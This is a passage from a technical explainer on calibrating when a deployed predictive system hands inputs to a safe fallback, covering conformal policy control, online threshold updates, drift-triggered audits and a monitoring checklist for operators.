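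With an exact-safe fallback, the operator can avoid this by putting the switched inputs back into the sample. An input that switched at the current threshold would also switch at any lower one, and its loss would be zero. The operator therefore knows the loss of every recent input at every threshold up to the current one, and can run the calibration algorithm on all of these inputs if it considers only those thresholds. But this method can only lower τ, so chance variation will gradually increase switching. To raise τ, the operator needs evidence about what the baseline would have done on the switched inputs.

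Offline replay is the easiest way to get data on the baseline. The operator runs the baseline on stored inputs without acting on its output, then compares the output with the known outcome. This works for questions with known answers, but not when the action changes the outcome. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) points out that calibrating on a fixed dataset means evaluating decisions that nobody took, which limits where this kind of calibration can be used. A simulator can sometimes supply the missing outcomes.

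Experts can also judge the baseline's proposed action on a random sample of switched inputs. If they label one in ten, each labelled case counts as ten. The sample must be random, because choosing cases that look suspicious would exaggerate the harm.

A third option, randomised retention, keeps the baseline on a small random share of the inputs that would otherwise switch. In the example, retaining 2% of them adds about 0.05 points of harm, which has to fit within the budget. Out of 10,000 inputs, this yields only 18 outcomes, about five of them harmful, and each represents 50 switched inputs, so the resulting estimate is rough. Retaining only inputs that score just above the threshold would give more useful evidence about the effect of a small increase in τ.

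Retention may be acceptable when the harm is a wrong trivia answer that the user can check. It would be wrong to leave suspected pneumonia untreated to collect calibration data, particularly when replay or expert review could provide the same information. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) studies the related problem of learning from partial feedback when a system should answer "I don't know."

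### Calibrating a new policy with a safe policy's data

Weighting can also correct for a change that the operator makes deliberately. *Conformal Policy Control*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, starts with data from a policy whose average harm is within the limit. It then calibrates how far a new, more ambitious policy may depart from the safe one. Nobody knows in advance how the world will respond to the new policy's actions, but the system can calculate how likely each policy is to take them. If the new policy takes an action twice as often as the safe one, each recorded use of that action counts twice:

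E_new[loss] = E_safe[(π_new / π_safe) · loss].

A conformal guarantee for a policy fixed in advance doesn't cover a policy chosen using the calibration data. Suppose we estimate the harm of many policies between the safe one and the new one, and deploy the most ambitious that looks safe. This choice favours policies whose harm the calibration data happen to understate. It is also circular, because it depends on the calibration data but determines the distribution for which the guarantee must hold.

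*Conformal Policy Control* makes the choice part of the calibration. It considers policies of the form

π_β ∝ min{π_new, β·π_safe},

where ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The number β limits how much more often the policy can take an action than the safe policy does, before rescaling. Suppose there are three actions, which do harm 1%, 2% and 10% of the time.

| Policy | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Expected harm |
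|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy (β = 0.25) | 80% | 15% | 5% | 1.6% |
| β = 0.5 | 67% | 25% | 8% | 2.0% |
| β = 2 | 33% | 50% | 17% | 3.0% |
| New policy (β = 10) | 20% | 30% | 50% | 5.8% |

With a 2% limit and known harm rates, the operator would choose β = 0.5. In practice, the operator knows only the safe policy's recorded losses. The method starts with the smallest β and computes the weighted average loss, assuming that the new case has the worst possible loss and the largest possible weight. It then raises β and stops at the last value before this average first exceeds the limit.

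The resulting guarantee isn't exactly the chosen limit α. If no loss exceeds B, expected harm is at most

α + max(α, B − α)·κ,

where κ is the expected relative difference in β when the calibration leaves out one case instead of another. For a yes-or-no harm and a 2% limit, a κ of just 1% raises the bound to almost 3%. The method therefore needs enough data for single cases to have very little influence on β.

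The first of the paper's three main experiments tests a companion method for losses that aren't monotone. The method removed doubtful claims from medical answers and kept the average share of false claims among those left at or below each target. In the second experiment, a system chose which examples to learn from, with a 20% limit on choices that broke a constraint. It met the limit and in some cases predicted better than an unrestricted system, apparently because it wasted fewer choices.

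In the third experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem modelled on the design of biological molecules. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals were infeasible. Limits above 60% slightly improved the final results, again by reducing wasted attempts. These limits are far looser than a harm budget of 1% or 2%, so the experiments provide little evidence of how useful the method is with strict budgets.

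The guarantee also assumes that the safe policy meets the limit, that the system can calculate the probability of each action, and that the mix of incoming situations stays the same. It holds only on average across situations. The proof uses exact weights, but the experiments used approximations because exact weights take too long to compute.

For a switching system, the most restrictive assumption is that each policy gives some probability to every action the other might take. A fallback that always orders a test produces no data about antibiotics, and no weighting of the data can make up for that. Mixing a little of the safe policy into the new one, as the paper suggests, doesn't help here because the missing data concern actions the safe policy never took. An operator could use the method only after logging some randomised choices, as in randomised retention.

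### Retesting when switching changes the situations

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, face a shift of this kind but don't correct for it in the first stage of their method. In their simulation, a car must overtake one vehicle and avoid an oncoming one. A basic controller drives while a learned estimate of the safety margin is above zero, and a learned safety controller takes over when it isn't.

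Because the estimate may be too optimistic, the paper subtracts a calibrated correction from the margin. But the calibration data came from runs with the uncorrected rule. The corrected rule switches earlier, so the car reaches different positions, and the paper acknowledges that this may violate exchangeability.

Tabbara and his co-authors trained five versions and tested each on 50 runs. With the basic controller alone, the car crashed or left the road in 46% of runs. The best version reduced this to 2%. The version with the largest correction, which therefore switched earliest, had the highest crash-or-departure rate of the five, at 22%. They attribute this to the safety controller having trained mostly in situations close to danger. When it took over much earlier, it met unfamiliar situations and sometimes behaved unsafely. Lowering the threshold may therefore increase harm if the fallback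 is learned.

The second stage tests the finished system on complete runs and counts failures. If one of 50 independent runs fails, the exact binomial bound puts the failure rate below 9.1% with 95% confidence. The earlier shift does not affect this test because every run uses the deployed rule. If the operator uses these runs to pick a version, or later changes the threshold, the system must be tested again on new runs.

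### Adjusting the threshold after each outcome

Instead of calibrating once, Lekeufack and colleagues adjust the system after every step. In the notation used here, their rule is

τₜ₊₁ = τₜ + η(ε − ℓₜ),

where ℓₜ is the loss at step t and η sets the size of the adjustments. With ε = 1%, a harm lowers the threshold by 0.99η and a harmless step raises it by 0.01η, so one harm offsets 99 harmless steps.

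Adding up the adjustments shows that total harm over t steps equals εt + (τ₁ − τₜ₊₁)/η. With an exact-safe fallback, harm stops once τ reaches 0, so τ can never fall below −η. The average harm over the first t steps is therefore at most

ε + (τ₁/η + 1)/t.

This bound holds for any sequence of inputs, even one chosen by an adversary. The rule uses only the outcomes of actions the system took, so it doesn't need to know what the baseline would have done on switched inputs. If the fallback needs K steps to take effect, as braking a car might, K replaces the 1 in the bound. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies* (2024) applies the same bound to systems with several agents.

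The bound applies to the long-run average and is loose at first. With a starting threshold of 0.3 and η = 0.01, the bound is 4.1% after 1,000 steps, 1.31% after 10,000 and 1.03% after 100,000.

It also permits bursts of harm, because the threshold rises during harmless periods. After 100,000 harmless steps, the threshold in this example would be 10.3. Scores never exceed 1, so about 940 harms could follow before the system switched any input. The operator can prevent this by capping τ at 1. The bound still holds, because the cap can only lower the threshold. About 100 harms in a row could still occur before the system switched every input. With η = 0.1, that number falls to about 10, but each harm then lowers the threshold by almost 0.1 and may send many more inputs to the fallback.

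Lekeufack and colleagues tested a version of the rule on a simulated robot that crossed a busy area among recorded pedestrians. The target was to stay at least 2 metres from the nearest person on average. With the smallest of four adjustment sizes, the average was 3.3 metres, well above the target, but the robot still collided with someone. With the three larger sizes, it reached its goal without a collision. The test used a single recorded scene, but it shows that a system can meet a target on average and still do the harm the target was meant to prevent.

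The rule needs prompt and complete harm labels. If labels arrive a week late, harm can continue for a week before the threshold adjusts. Unreported harms are worse, because the rule counts those steps as harmless and raises the threshold. The rule is therefore better suited to frequent, minor harms with quick feedback than to rare and serious ones.

### Detecting drift without needless interventions

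*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) combines warning signs that need no labels, such as a change in the model's uncertainty, with small random audits. The system uses each audit to calculate an upper confidence bound on its current error rate. If the bound exceeds 20%, the system sends inputs to a fallback and schedules either retraining or a return to an earlier model.

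One test used tissue images from a sequence of hospitals. A false intervention is a step when the system acts even though its error rate is already below the target, and a violation is a step when the error rate is above the target.

| Method | False interventions | Violations | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm without any action | 5% | 46 | 210 |
| Continuous adaptation | 82% | 3 | 74 |
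| Retraining on a schedule | 21% | 9 | 96 |
| Their controller without the audit bound | 16% | 7 | 98 |
| Their full controller | 10% | 0 | 62 |

In two other tests, the audit bound reduced false interventions from 19% to 13% and from 17% to 9%.

These results don't fit the published settings. The controller audits at most 64 labels at a time, and with 64 labels the paper's formula adds at least 30 percentage points to the measured error. The bound could therefore never fall below the 20% target, even if the audit found no errors, and the system would have used the fallback at every step. Getting below 20% would take at least 180 error-free labels at the first step and about 370 by the thousandth. The reported results must have come from other settings or another formula, so they are weak evidence that audits reduce false interventions.

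Requiring random audits is sound regardless. Lamaakal and colleagues suggest reserving a small part of the labelling budget for randomly chosen cases and using the rest for diagnosis.

### A monitoring routine

For every input, the operator should log:

- the input itself, or as much of it as privacy rules allow, and the time;
- the score, the threshold, and the versions of the baseline, score and fallback;
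- the baseline's proposed action, even when the fallback took over;
- the action taken, and its probability if the system chose at random;
- the outcome, when it became known, and whether the case was part of a random audit.

The operator should also regularly audit a random sample of recent inputs. With an exact-safe fallback, switched inputs count as harmless, so only the kept ones need labels. Suppose the budget is 2%, the operator audits 1,000 independent inputs a month, and 30 or more harms trigger an alarm. If the true rate is 2%, a false alarm occurs in about 2% of audits, or roughly once in four years. If the rate has risen to 4%, the audit triggers the alarm 96% of the time. A rise to 2.8%, as in the example where group B doubled, triggers it only 38% of the time. The operator should therefore also track the scores and add up harms over several months.

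These responses assume an exact-safe fallback and the same 2% budget.

| What the operator observes | Response |
|---|---|
| A new baseline, score, fallback or loss table is ready | Recalibrate before release, and run the old version until then |
| The distribution of scores changes clearly | Audit immediately, and recalibrate on recent inputs |
| An audit finds 30 to 39 harms in 1,000 inputs | Recalibrate immediately, allowing only a lower threshold |
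| An audit finds 40 or more | Send everything to the fallback until recalibration is complete |
| Scores are missing, or harm labels stop arriving | Send the affected inputs to the fallback |
| A serious harm appears that the loss table omits | Stop the affected actions, and recheck both the loss table and the fallback |
| The switch rate seems too high | Replay or label switched inputs before raising the threshold |

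In an emergency, sending everything to the fallback is safe only if the fallback can handle the extra load and any unfamiliar situations. Otherwise, the operator needs another option, such as pausing the service or returning to an earlier baseline whose calibration still applies.

When a fallback that never causes harm handles every input, audits find no harm even if the baseline is unsafe, so their results can't justify restarting the baseline. Before restarting it, the operator has to test the baseline on recent inputs, by replay or expert labelling, and then set a new threshold from the results.
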